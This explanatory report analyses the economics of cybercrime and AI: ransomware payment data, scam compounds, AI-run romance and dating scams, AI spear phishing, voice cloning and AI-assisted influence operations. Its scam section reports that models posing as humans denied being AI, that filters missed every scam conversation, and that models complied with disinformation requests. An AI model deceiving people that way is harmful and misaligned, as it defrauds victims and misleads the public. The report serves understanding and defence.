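Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, publishes quarterly figures from its own cases. The figures below come from Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) and *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026), and from *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), published by its parent company, Veeam.

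| Quarter of 2026 | Share of victims paying | Average payment | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 23% | $680,081 | $300,750 |
| Second | 19%, a record low | $1,880,612 | $150,000 |
| Third | Just over 20% | $1,025,278 | $400,000 |

Claimed ransomware attacks kept rising in the third quarter of 2026. Coker (2026) reports in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627, up 61 per cent from a year earlier and its highest quarterly figure on record. The organisations concerned had confirmed only 247 of them. Another company, GuidePoint, counted a record 2,760 victims.

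GuidePoint's clients show the same pattern on a small scale. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that the firm handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter, up from 18 a year earlier. The share of clients paying fell from half to just under 21 per cent, while the average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000. These figures imply that nine clients paid about $2.2 million in total in the 2025 quarter, and six paid about $1.9 million in the 2026 quarter. With numbers this small, two or three different decisions would have reversed the fall in total payments.

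### Why surveys find more victims paying

The security company Proofpoint found that a much higher share of victims paid, 54 per cent worldwide and 58 per cent in Britain, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026). Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches falls in between. It found that 69 per cent refused to pay, as Trent (2026) reports in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*.

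| Source | Whom it counts | Share paying |
|---|---|---|
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Its own clients | 19% |
| GuidePoint, third quarter of 2026 | 29 clients, mostly with severe cases | Just under 21% |
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims claimed by gangs, compared with traced payments | 28% |
| Verizon, 2026 | Ransomware victims among the breaches it examined | 31% |
| Proofpoint, 2026 | Organisations that report extortion | 54% |

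These groups differ in ways that could explain most of the gap. Coveware's clients have hired advisers who generally recommend against paying. Chainalysis misses payments it can't trace and counts victims that gangs falsely claim, and both errors lower its figure. A survey can pick up undisclosed payments that no specialist handled, but its answers depend on who responds and what they remember.

Counting organisations instead of attacks also raises the share that paid. If an organisation has a 23 per cent chance of paying each time and suffers three attacks, the chance that it pays at least once is 1 − 0.77³, or 54 per cent. Few organisations are likely to have suffered three attacks, so this can only be part of the explanation.

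It is also uncertain how sharply payment rates fell. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's rates as 78.9 per cent in 2022, 72.2 in 2023, 63.8 in 2024 and 28.8 in 2025. Coveware's quarterly rates fell much less, from an average of about 30 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2025. A sudden collapse in 2025 is therefore doubtful, but both series declined, and total payments did not grow.

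### CL0P's purchased exploits

The CL0P gang was one of the few criminal groups that regularly used zero-days, and its campaigns were a test of how much bought expertise could earn. Five times since 2021, it has acquired an exploit for software that many companies use to store or transfer files, or to run their business, copied as much data as it could before anyone noticed, and then threatened to publish it. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) compares the results.

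| Software attacked | Year | Organisations affected | Estimated share paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion | 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% |
| GoAnywhere | 2023 | 100–150 | About 20% |
| MOVEit | 2023 | 2,000–3,000, directly or indirectly | About 2.5% |
| Cleo | 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite | 2025 | Hundreds | Among the lowest of the five |

The first exploit reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and Coveware thinks the campaign earned tens of millions. If the exploit cost $300,000 and the campaign brought in $20 million, the expert labour cost 1.5 per cent of the proceeds, so getting the exploit for free would barely have changed the profit.

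For a while, CL0P could make up for victims' reluctance to pay by attacking more organisations. If the estimates are right, 50 to 75 organisations paid after the MOVEit attack, compared with 20 to 30 after GoAnywhere. MOVEit had about 20 times as many victims but only two or three times as many payers. Later, attacking more organisations no longer made up for the refusals, at least among the cases Coveware handled, and its estimates are based only on those cases.

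Victims in the MOVEit case could often work out what CL0P had taken, and the Cleo data was not very sensitive. Those facts could explain why more victims didn't pay, but they don't apply to the Oracle campaign, where the data was sensitive and most victims couldn't tell what had been stolen. In 2021, many victims in that position would have paid. Coveware thinks companies have learned how little they get for paying. Payment doesn't remove the legal duty to report a breach, and it does little to prevent lawsuits.

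A gang also cannot prove that it has deleted stolen data, whereas a victim who pays for a decryption key can test it at once. When police raided the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found data that victims had paid it to delete. In June 2026 another gang stole customer records held by the software company Klue. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the threats continued after a reported payment, and that a second group turned out to have samples of the data. Greater hacking skill, whether human or AI, does not make a gang's promise to delete data more believable.

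CL0P is still active. Comparitech counted 48 attacks claimed by the gang in the third quarter of 2026, up from one in the second.

### The Silent Ransom Group leak

One gang appears to have extorted large sums through data theft alone. In early October 2026, an unidentified source published thousands of internal messages from the Silent Ransom Group, a Russia-based gang that targets law firms. The gang allegedly took $207 million from 27 firms in six months (Paganini, 2026, *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files*). That would average $7.7 million per firm and equal a quarter of all the ransoms Chainalysis traced in 2025.

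The total remains an allegation. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, describes an archive that mixes apparent records of extortion with boasts, abandoned plans and violent fantasies. Chainalysis connected some of its cryptocurrency addresses to known extortions by the group but would not vouch for the rest. Coveware's records do support the claim of very large payments, since a few payments from law firms raised its second-quarter average while the median halved.

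The group's success depended on labour that CL0P's mass campaigns mostly did without. Its members phoned lawyers while posing as technical support, and sometimes sent recruits into offices to access the computers. AI could take over much of the research and some of the calls, so skill at deceiving people may still raise income where the victim's secrets are valuable enough. The group would still need people willing to walk into an office, and there are few suitable victims. Coveware expects the campaign to reach most of the hundred leading US law firms before it ends. The leak also named several victims that had paid to keep their cases secret, which gives the next firm another reason to refuse to pay.

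### Where more labour could raise income

AI could help gangs most by making it easier to return to attacks that stop a business from operating. Coveware finds that disruption is the strongest reason victims pay and that theft alone "converts poorly". In the second quarter of 2026, only 15 per cent of its clients whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid. Gangs have moved towards theft partly because locking a whole network takes more work and is more likely to trigger alarms. If AI does that work, they can go back to the more profitable method, and Coveware already expects some of them to do so. Coker mentions a campaign in July 2026 that researchers believe was the first ransomware attack driven entirely by AI. Good backups would still let many victims refuse to pay.

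Gangs can also put more effort into persuasion. Some now read stolen files to make their threats more specific, or contact a victim's employees and customers. In mid-2025, researchers found groups trying out AI negotiators. An AI system can do this work for hundreds of victims at once. This may extract more money from undecided victims, but a company that has decided not to negotiate won't read the messages.

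AI may keep gangs in business when few victims pay, even if the gangs earn no more in total, because it reduces the cost of each attack. If attacking one organisation costs $20,000 and the average payment is $400,000, a gang breaks even when 5 per cent of victims pay. If AI reduces the cost to $4,000, the gang breaks even when 1 per cent pay.

### Damage when nobody pays

Gangs' income is a poor measure of the harm they do. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of damage, roughly three times the total ransoms that Chainalysis traced that year. When the government of Berlin refused to pay in 2026, its attackers published 5.7 terabytes of stolen data, including citizens' personal information.

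Cash-out limits this kind of harm much less. A gang that fails to collect has usually done the damage already, and cheaper labour lets it try more often. Disappointing income may eventually persuade profit-seeking gangs to stop, but it gives vandals and hostile states no reason to, because they don't need a mule, launderer or willing payer. Florêncio and Herley suggested in 2012 that hackers' shift from sport to profit was good news, because getting away with money is much harder than "simply smashing things up".

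## Scams and impersonation fraud

Scammers persuade victims to make the payment themselves, which avoids much of the trouble of getting stolen money past a bank. This takes time, because somebody has to find people with money, answer their questions, calm their doubts and keep in touch for days or months. Most of this is routine labour, which AI now supplies cheaply. Fraud should therefore be one of the harms AI increases most, unless scammers run short of something else.

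### What victims lose

The American public reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024 (*2025 IC3 Annual Report*, 2026). Online fraud accounted for $17.7 billion of this. The 2025 figures are the first to include a count of complaints that mention AI.

| Type of fraud | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss | Share of losses in complaints mentioning AI |
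|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 | 0.9% |
| Romance and false friendship | 23,159 | $929 million | $40,100 | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | $24,600 | 0.9% |
| All complaints, including other crimes | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion | $20,700 | 4.3% |

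The most expensive frauds in the table all depend on the victim trusting someone. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager or supplier and asks an employee to send a payment. Investment fraud usually takes a long conversation.

The AI column is a poor measure of AI's role. The FBI notes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, and nobody can tell from a fluent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. Some complaints may mention AI only because the scammer was selling shares in an imaginary AI company. Even a perfect count of scams that used AI would include many that would have worked with a human writer. The 4.3 per cent figure could therefore overstate or understate the losses that AI has added.

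### Filtering for likely victims

In the best-known email scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa. Most people find the story ridiculous, and many have already heard of it. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012), Herley argued that the absurdity helps the scammers. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a conversation that takes hours, and the scammer loses money on people who reply and later back out. A ridiculous story puts most of those people off before they reply.

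The condition that decides which networks are worth attacking also applies, in simplified form, to conversations. One is worth having if

p × R > c

where p is now the chance that the person will eventually pay, R the amount they would pay and c the whole cost of the conversation. If R is $2,000 and a conversation costs $100, the scammer should continue only with people who have more than a 5 per cent chance of paying. If the cost falls tenfold to $10, anyone with more than a 0.5 per cent chance is worth talking to.

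The scammer cannot observe p and has to choose a story that attracts the right people. Suppose a million people receive the email and 1,000 of them could be talked into paying $2,000. A plausible story gets replies from 60 per cent of those 1,000 and 2 per cent of everyone else. An absurd one gets replies from 20 per cent of the 1,000 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Plausible story | Absurd story |
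|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who will pay | 600 | 200 |
| Replies from people who won't | 19,980 | 999 |
| Money taken | $1,200,000 | $400,000 |
| Profit at $100 per conversation | –$858,000 | $280,100 |
| Profit at $10 per conversation | $994,200 | $388,010 |

If each conversation costs the scammer $100, the plausible story loses money, so the scammer uses the absurd one and finds 200 victims. At $10, the plausible story earns more, so the scammer switches to it and finds 600 victims. The extra 400 are people whom the absurd story would have put off, so the increase doesn't require a more persuasive scammer or more gullible people.

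Herley finds that a scammer's success depends heavily on how rare potential victims are. In one of his examples, making them ten times rarer reduces the number found a thousandfold, because the scammer has to filter so strictly. Using software to hold the conversations counteracts this and makes unusual kinds of victim worth looking for. It also makes scammers harder to resist by wasting their time, since the long, pointless replies that some people enjoy sending hardly matter to a scammer whose software writes the answers.

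The gain has a limit, however. In the example, even if conversation were free, a scammer could find at most 1,000 victims among those million people, and rivals with the same software would compete for the same victims.

### The scam compounds of South-East Asia

Cryptocurrency investment fraud causes the largest losses in the FBI's figures. It cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, a quarter more than the year before. According to the FBI, criminal organisations in South-East Asia run most of it and use victims of human trafficking as forced labour. The UN human rights office estimated in August 2023 that such groups could be forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams.

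*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how this labour is organised. Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also spoke to five scam victims and identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

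Romance-baiting scams have three stages. Workers contact large numbers of strangers and drop those who seem poor or suspicious. They then spend weeks building a friendship or romance with the others by text message. Once a victim trusts them, a senior staff member takes over and steers the victim into a fake investment.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on the first two stages. They followed scripts and playbooks, and new arrivals could start without experience. Technology was not scarce either, since one survivor had heard that a ready-made fake investment site cost a little over $200. If the same proportion held among the 220,000 people in the UN estimate, about 190,000 would be doing routine conversation, though this is a large extrapolation from one division.

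The gangs' use of forced labour is evidence that willing workers were scarce. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that landowners tended to impose serfdom where land was plentiful and workers were scarce, because free workers could demand too much. Similarly, the gangs would not need to pay smugglers, guards and corrupt officials if enough people would willingly do the work at a wage the gangs liked. By the workaround test, the gangs were short of hours of routine labour rather than skill, since it would make little sense to staff the business with kidnapped beginners if skill were scarce.

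Gangs may coerce workers both to save on wages and because captives find it harder to leave, inform the police or start a rival business. An AI system offers gangs the same advantages and does not need a building that police can raid.

### Can AI replace the workers?

All 34 insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used AI every day. Workers pasted a victim's messages into a chatbot and asked it to draft a reply, translate it or make it sound more educated. They also used face-swapping software for short video calls. Some compounds were experimenting with letting one worker hold several conversations at once. Nobody reported that AI was running the whole trust-building stage. The main reason insiders gave was that trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to AI models.

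The researchers ran a week-long trial to test whether AI could do the job. Volunteers, who thought the study was about online relationships, chatted by text with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent that imitated human typing, delays and mistakes. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' methods, but without any romance. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

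Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46 per cent) did what the AI asked and four (18 per cent) did what the human asked. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI than in the human, and a difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.007). One volunteer called the AI's companionship "almost addictive".

The trial is good evidence that AI could sustain a friendly deception for a week, but weaker evidence that it outperforms professional scammers. The human partners were university staff who had six hours' training and chatted as part of their regular duties. They lacked the experience of a scam compound worker and did not have the same reason to fear failure. The two partners also recommended different apps, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other. Installing an app is much easier than handing over savings, and volunteers had to keep chatting,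 whereas real targets can ignore a stranger. On the other hand, the AI agent ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and today's are far better.

AI developers' safeguards did little to stop romance-baiting conversations. Three leading models, when instructed to pose as a person, denied being AI every time they were asked directly. Three commercial filters correctly flagged none of 250 simulated conversations, because almost every message was simply kind.

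The 87 per cent figure is the share of staff doing work that looks suitable for AI, but nobody measured how much of that work AI could do. Automating all of it would still leave other limits. In a division of 300, 39 people would remain to handle the final stage, management, laundering and technical work. If AI let the division build ten times as many relationships, those 39 would have ten times as many victims to deal with. Insiders said gangs trusted only their best people with the final stage, since one error could waste weeks of work. The gang might then choose only the richest victims, which would raise the average loss rather than the number of people defrauded.

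### A dating network with 4,700 invented people

By 2026 at least one operation had automated most of its conversations with users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with characters played by Anthropic's model, Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Users had to buy credits to keep chatting and believed that everyone they met was real.

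That is nearly 170,000 messages a day. If a person can write 100 messages an hour for ten hours a day, writing that many would take about 170 people working every day. The cost barrier that the compound insiders described had evidently fallen far enough for this business, which took small payments from many users and could not have afforded much labour for each.

The studio still had to hire people, roughly one for every three AI characters, to provide real faces and real accounts. They made live video calls and followed users on social media, which convinced users that the apps were genuine. Better video generation will probably replace some of this work too. Anthropic does not say how much money the studio made, so the case shows how much conversation AI can supply but not how much fraud resulted.

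### Tailored phishing

Skill was scarcer in some other kinds of deception. Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Most are generic, and a beginner can send thousands. A message that refers to the recipient's real work, colleagues and plans is far more convincing, but somebody has to research each recipient and write well in their language.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) compared generic and tailored phishing messages in a test with 101 volunteers. Of those who received a generic message, 12 per cent clicked the link. The click rate was 54 per cent for messages tailored by human experts, the same for messages that AI researched and wrote alone, and 56 per cent when a person checked and improved the AI's work. The AI found accurate and useful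 information about 88 per cent of the volunteers.

These results help to explain why criminals mostly sent generic messages. Suppose an expert takes half an hour to tailor a message. In an eight-hour day, the expert can send 16 and expect about nine clicks at the volunteers' click rates, whereas 1,000 generic messages would bring 120. If AI can tailor all 1,000, they would bring 540. Real click rates are much lower, but the comparison works the same way. AI therefore makes it worthwhile to tailor messages to ordinary targets, when previously only valuable ones justified the effort.

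In tests by Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing, an AI agent's phishing messages were 31 per cent less effective than those of human specialists in 2023 but 24 per cent more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt sells protection against such messages, so independent tests would be more convincing. In another 2025 experiment, Heiding and Lermen worked with the news agency Reuters to send AI-written messages to 108 older volunteers, and about 11 per cent clicked. That study had no human-written messages for comparison, so it doesn't show whether AI made the messages more effective.

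Scammers also need more than a click to get a payment. Phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) produced 191,561 complaints to the FBI in 2025, more than any other type of crime, but losses of only $216 million, or about $1,100 per complaint. Business email compromise had about an eighth as many complaints but 14 times the losses. (The FBI assigns each complaint to one type, so some phishing messages that led to larger crimes probably appear under those.) Businesses can also prevent losses from a convincing email by phoning the supplier on a known number before changing its bank details.

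### Cloned voices and faces

Impersonating a particular person by voice or video once required a gifted mimic or an expert in visual effects. Software can now do it from recordings of that person. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the company's finance chief and several colleagues were all fakes.

Voice-cloning scams are frightening, but they account for a small part of recorded losses. Victims told the FBI that they lost a little over $5 million in 2025 to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. AI-related business email compromise, which can involve cloned voices, cost just over $30 million. Both figures exclude people who never realised that the voice was artificial. Even if the true total were ten times as high, it would be about $350 million, or 2 per cent of online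 fraud losses.

One reason may be that scammers rarely needed an exact imitation. Someone who believes their bank is calling has usually never heard that employee's voice. A cloned voice helps most when the victim knows the person well, but then the victim can hang up and call the person back. But a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment can reach thousands of people who have no way to call the celebrity. Investment fraud made up $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses.

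### North Korean workers in remote jobs

For years North Korea has sent skilled programmers to find remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Their wages go to the government, which international sanctions cut off from most lawful income. A UN panel estimated in 2024 that the scheme earned $250 million to $600 million a year.

Skilled labour seems to have been the limit here. A case study in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) covers workers who used Claude to get and keep such jobs. Earlier workers had needed years of specialised training, which Anthropic calls "a major bottleneck" for the regime. Some of the workers using Claude could not write basic code or communicate professionally in English without AI, yet they passed technical interviews at reputable technology companies and did the work well enough to stay.

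Anthropic's evidence shows that untrained people can now hold these jobs, which is a slightly weaker claim than its conclusion that AI has eliminated the training constraint. Testing whether training had been the binding constraint would also require the number of workers before and after, which Anthropic's account of the bottleneck doesn't give. The scheme also needs somebody in the employer's country to receive the laptop that the employer posts and keep it connected. In 2025 an American court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for providing this service. According to the US Justice Department, she had helped North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 companies and earn $17 million.

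As training becomes less important, the supply of such helpers and convincing identities should become the main limit on the scheme. The FBI mentions applicants whose lip movements do not match their voices in video interviews, and thinks the usual aim is access to the company's network. In-person interviews would expose most of these disguises, but would make applying somewhat harder for honest applicants who live far away. Employers may also hire fewer junior programmers if AI can do the same work, and the scheme would then run short of jobs.

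### What bank checks can stop

British data separate frauds in which the victim approves the payment from those in which a criminal makes it. The first kind, called authorised push payment fraud, covers most of the scams in this section. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade association, puts losses from authorised fraud at £576.4 million in 2025, up 19 per cent. Losses from payments the victim did not approve fell by 5 per cent to £703.4 million.

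| Authorised scam | Losses in 2025 | Compared with earlier years |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices with altered bank details | £41.3 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Fake instructions from a chief executive | £5.6 million | Lowest since 2021 |
| Impersonation of a bank or the police | £55.5 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Other impersonation | £36.9 million | Lowest since 2020 |
| Goods that never arrive | £118.1 million | Highest on record |
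| Fake investments | £221.5 million | Highest on record |
| Romance | £39.2 million | Highest on record |
| Fees paid in advance for nothing | £58.4 million | Highest on record |

In the first four scams, the victim means to pay a genuine person or company, but the money goes to someone else. British banks compare the name the customer types with the name on the receiving account and warn the customer if they differ, which gives someone who thinks they are paying their solicitor a good reason to stop. In the last four, the victim knows whom they are paying and believes the story, so the names match and warnings have little effect. Losses from the last four rose by 35 per cent to about £437 million, while losses from the first four fell by roughly 13 per cent to £139 million.

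Losses from scams that impersonate a chief executive or a bank fell, even though AI should be especially useful for them. They might have fallen further without AI, but better impersonation evidently did not overcome the banks' checks and customers' growing caution. Scams that build trust over time grew quickly. Some of that growth comes from older scams, because victims of investment and romance scams can take years to realise they have been defrauded, and UK Finance counts the loss only when somebody confirms the fraud.

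In the United States, by contrast, reported losses to government impersonation among people aged 60 and over roughly doubled in a year, from $208 million to $413 million, according to FBI figures. This may be partly because name checks are much less common there. But the two countries differ in many other ways, and victims may also have become more willing to report losses.

Checks can also reduce how much criminals take from each fraud. Criminals who have stolen card details now often need to trick the cardholder into revealing a one-time passcode. In 2025 the number of frauds using stolen card details for remote purchases rose by 13 per cent to 3.2 million, but losses rose by only 3 per cent. The average loss was £132, down from £300 in 2016. Doing more work for less money per victim only makes sense if criminals' labour is cheap.

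The number of victims also rose more slowly than the number of attempts. In a foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch, a company that sells fraud detection, says that scam attempts at nine British financial institutions rose by 62 per cent in 2025. The number of authorised scams across the industry rose by 7 per cent. The two figures cover different groups of banks, and better detection may have inflated the figure for attempts. BioCatch attributes some of the growth to AI but does not measure how much.

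### Refunding the victims

Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims of scams in which the customer was tricked into authorising a payment. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026), victims had recovered £316 million by the end of March 2026, or 88 per cent of the money lost in cases that the rule covers. Banks rejected only 3 per cent of claims on the grounds that the customer had been too careless.

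However, the rule does not cover transfers abroad or between accounts at the same bank. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* reports refunds of £354.3 million for 2025, 61 per cent of all authorised losses. The consumer group Which? notes a sharp rise in scams involving the excluded transfers. Scammers may have moved to payments that banks have less reason to stop, although these figures alone cannot prove it.

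Refunding a victim takes no money back from the scammer, so it can reduce fraud only by giving banks a reason to block more payments. Refunds could also help scammers if they made customers less careful, but banks reject few claims, which gives little sign of widespread carelessness, at least by the banks' judgment.

UK Finance wants technology and telephone companies to share the cost, since 66 per cent of authorised scams begin online and another 17 per cent by phone or text. The banks would benefit, but the change would also put pressure on scammers' access to victims. A scammer with a thousand AI agents still has to reach people through an app, advertising system or phone network that another company runs. When British banks shared their intelligence with one large platform, it detected 30 per cent more fraudulent adverts.

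## Influence operations

Influence operations depend on the same platforms as scams, but their organisers want to change what a public believes or does, and most aren't after its money. Many work for governments, so they don't need a way to cash out. They have to write the content, run accounts to post it from, get real people to see it and change some of those people's minds. AI can do nearly all of the writing and a growing share of the account work. Getting people to see the content and changing their minds also depend on the audience.

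### Staff and pay at the Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg with close links to the Russian government, ran an operation against the 2016 US presidential election. The Grand Jury for the District of Columbia, in *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC* (2018), alleged that it employed hundreds of people, more than 80 of them on its American project by July 2016. They posed as Americans on social media, working day and night shifts to match US time zones. Nextgov's *Russia’s Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017) and Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) summarise an investigation by the Russian news outlet RBC into the project's pay and spending.

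| Item | RBC's figure |
|---|---|
| Writer's pay | About $1,000 a month |
| Manager's pay | About $2,100 a month |
| All salaries | Nearly $1 million a year |
| Social media promotion | About $120,000 over two years |
| Support for about 100 activists in the US | About $80,000 over two years |

Eighty writers at $1,000 a month would cost $960,000 a year, so the salary estimate probably covers only the American project. Over two years, salaries would have taken about $2 million of a $2.2 million budget, or 91 per cent, leaving aside offices and equipment. If that labour had been free, the same budget could have paid for 11 times as much activity.

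Labour was therefore the main expense, but it was cheap, so routine writing was not scarce by the price test. The Agency was part of Project Lakhta, a wider operation that also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and people in the European Union. The project's monthly budget exceeded $1.25 million by September 2016, and the US Department of Justice put its proposed budget from January 2016 to June 2018 at more than $35 million. An organisation with that much money could have hired many more writers at $1,000 a month if it had expected them to make a large difference.

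People who knew the audience were harder to hire. According to the grand jury, two employees toured at least nine US states in June 2014 to gather intelligence. Others, posing as Americans, learned from a Texas activist to focus on "purple states", which either party could win.

Convincing journalism was also hard to produce. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes a website run by Russian military intelligence whose invented journalists copied one another's work until an editor at another publication noticed. The Agency later hired real freelance journalists who didn't know whom they were working for, but some investigated and found out. This risky workaround suggests that the Agency was short of people who could write like locals, despite having plenty of staff.

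### What AI saves on writing

In January 2023, Goldstein and colleagues forecast that language models would make propaganda cheaper, attract new propagandists and help foreigners write like locals. They also expected operations to become harder to detect, because investigators had often caught them by finding the same text on many accounts.

Their argument about cost allows for a person who checks the AI's work. If a reviewer can read r posts in the time it takes to write one, and a proportion p of the AI's posts are usable, AI saves money when

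r × p > 1

If a reviewer can read five model-written posts in the time it takes to write one, using the model saves money as long as more than a fifth of the posts are usable. This calculation ignores the small cost of running the model.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated how much language models could save propagandists on writing posts. Job adverts and news reports about Russian operations suggested that writers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and produced 5 to 25 posts an hour, at an average cost of about 44 cents a post. Generating a post with a model cost 0.06 to 2.4 cents, but a person might still have to review it. If a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, each review costs about 8.8 cents. If the model also costs 1 cent a post and half its output is usable, each usable post costs (8.8 + 1) ÷ 0.5, or about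 20 cents. Musser estimated that a highly reliable model could save up to 70 per cent of the cost of writing. Most of the remaining cost was the reviewer's wages, so an operator who trusts the model enough to skip the review saves nearly the whole cost of writing.

The quality of AI writing is no longer much of an obstacle. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models with requests for false material about British elections, including claims about individual politicians and local voting arrangements. Most models broadly complied. In experiments with 2,340 participants, most models released since 2022 produced text that people failed to recognise as AI-written more than half the time. All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, and several can run on an operator's own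 computer, where no company can withdraw access.

Musser also notes that some operations may spend less on writing than on maintaining a network of fake accounts or finding the right channels. For those operations, even free writing would cut the total cost by less than half.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied a real operation that started using AI partway through. DCWeekly looked like a Washington news site but belonged to a Russian network, and its journalists did not exist. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles word for word from a few partisan websites. From 20 September its operators used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The date is clear because some published articles still contained text from the model's instructions, including a note that mentioned a "cynical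 tone" towards the US government and NATO.

Wack and colleagues collected 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The baseline for this comparison excludes a slump in the two months before the change, because including it would have exaggerated the increase. The average variety of topics within each article also rose, from 0.29 to 0.45. This is only indirect evidence that the site as a whole covered a wider range, but the operators also drew on a broader set of sources.

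In a test of persuasiveness, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, with no significant difference between them. Readers also found the site equally credible with either set.

The study is good evidence that a working operation could produce more with AI without becoming less persuasive. Wack and colleagues can't rule out that the operators hired staff or changed their plans at the same time. The comparison also understates how much labour AI can replace, because the old method was copying, which takes very little. Rewriting articles from mainstream sources by hand would have taken far more.

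Publishing 2.4 times as many articles did not necessarily give the site 2.4 times as much influence. Its purpose was to spread a small number of invented stories, and most of the articles were there to make it look like a real newspaper. The invented stories were much more useful to the operators than the thousands of routine articles. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated one claiming that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts.

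### Buying and running accounts

Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, so each fake account needs a working number. Sellers provide these through "SIM farms", which hold thousands of SIM cards and pass on the codes. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at Cambridge run an index of daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries, which they introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). The averages below, for the year to July 2025, come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*.

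| Country or platform | Average price of one verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |
| WhatsApp, worldwide | $1.02 |
| Telegram, worldwide | $0.89 |
| X and Instagram, worldwide | $0.10 |

A thousand American phone verifications would cost about $260, little more than a week's pay for one of the Agency's writers. But when the researchers tried to open American Facebook accounts, one large seller's codes worked only 21 per cent of the time, while another's worked more than 90 per cent of the time. If buyers pay for failed codes, each account from the worse seller costs nearly five times the listed price. Much of the difference arises because some sellers use virtual phone numbers, which platforms have learned to block. Sellers who use physical SIM cards need large banks of phones.

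Phone numbers are a material input that AI cannot supply, and governments can make them more expensive. The researchers attribute the high price of accounts in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. But a Facebook account registered in a country where accounts are cheap can post about an election in a country where they are expensive. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts show a phone number, so an operator who wants to look local has to buy a local one. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 15 per cent on WhatsApp and 12 per cent on Telegram, but there was no such link on Facebook or Instagram. By the price test, local messaging accounts become slightly scarcer when demand rises before an election. The price data do not identify the buyers, and a 15 per cent rise on a one-dollar account would not stop a government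 from buying it.

A new account also has no friends, followers or history, and the platform may soon delete it. Social media bots sold on criminal forums have the same weakness. Keeping accounts active used to take a lot of routine labour, but AI now does some of it. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also used it to tidy lists of usernames and write reports for their superiors.

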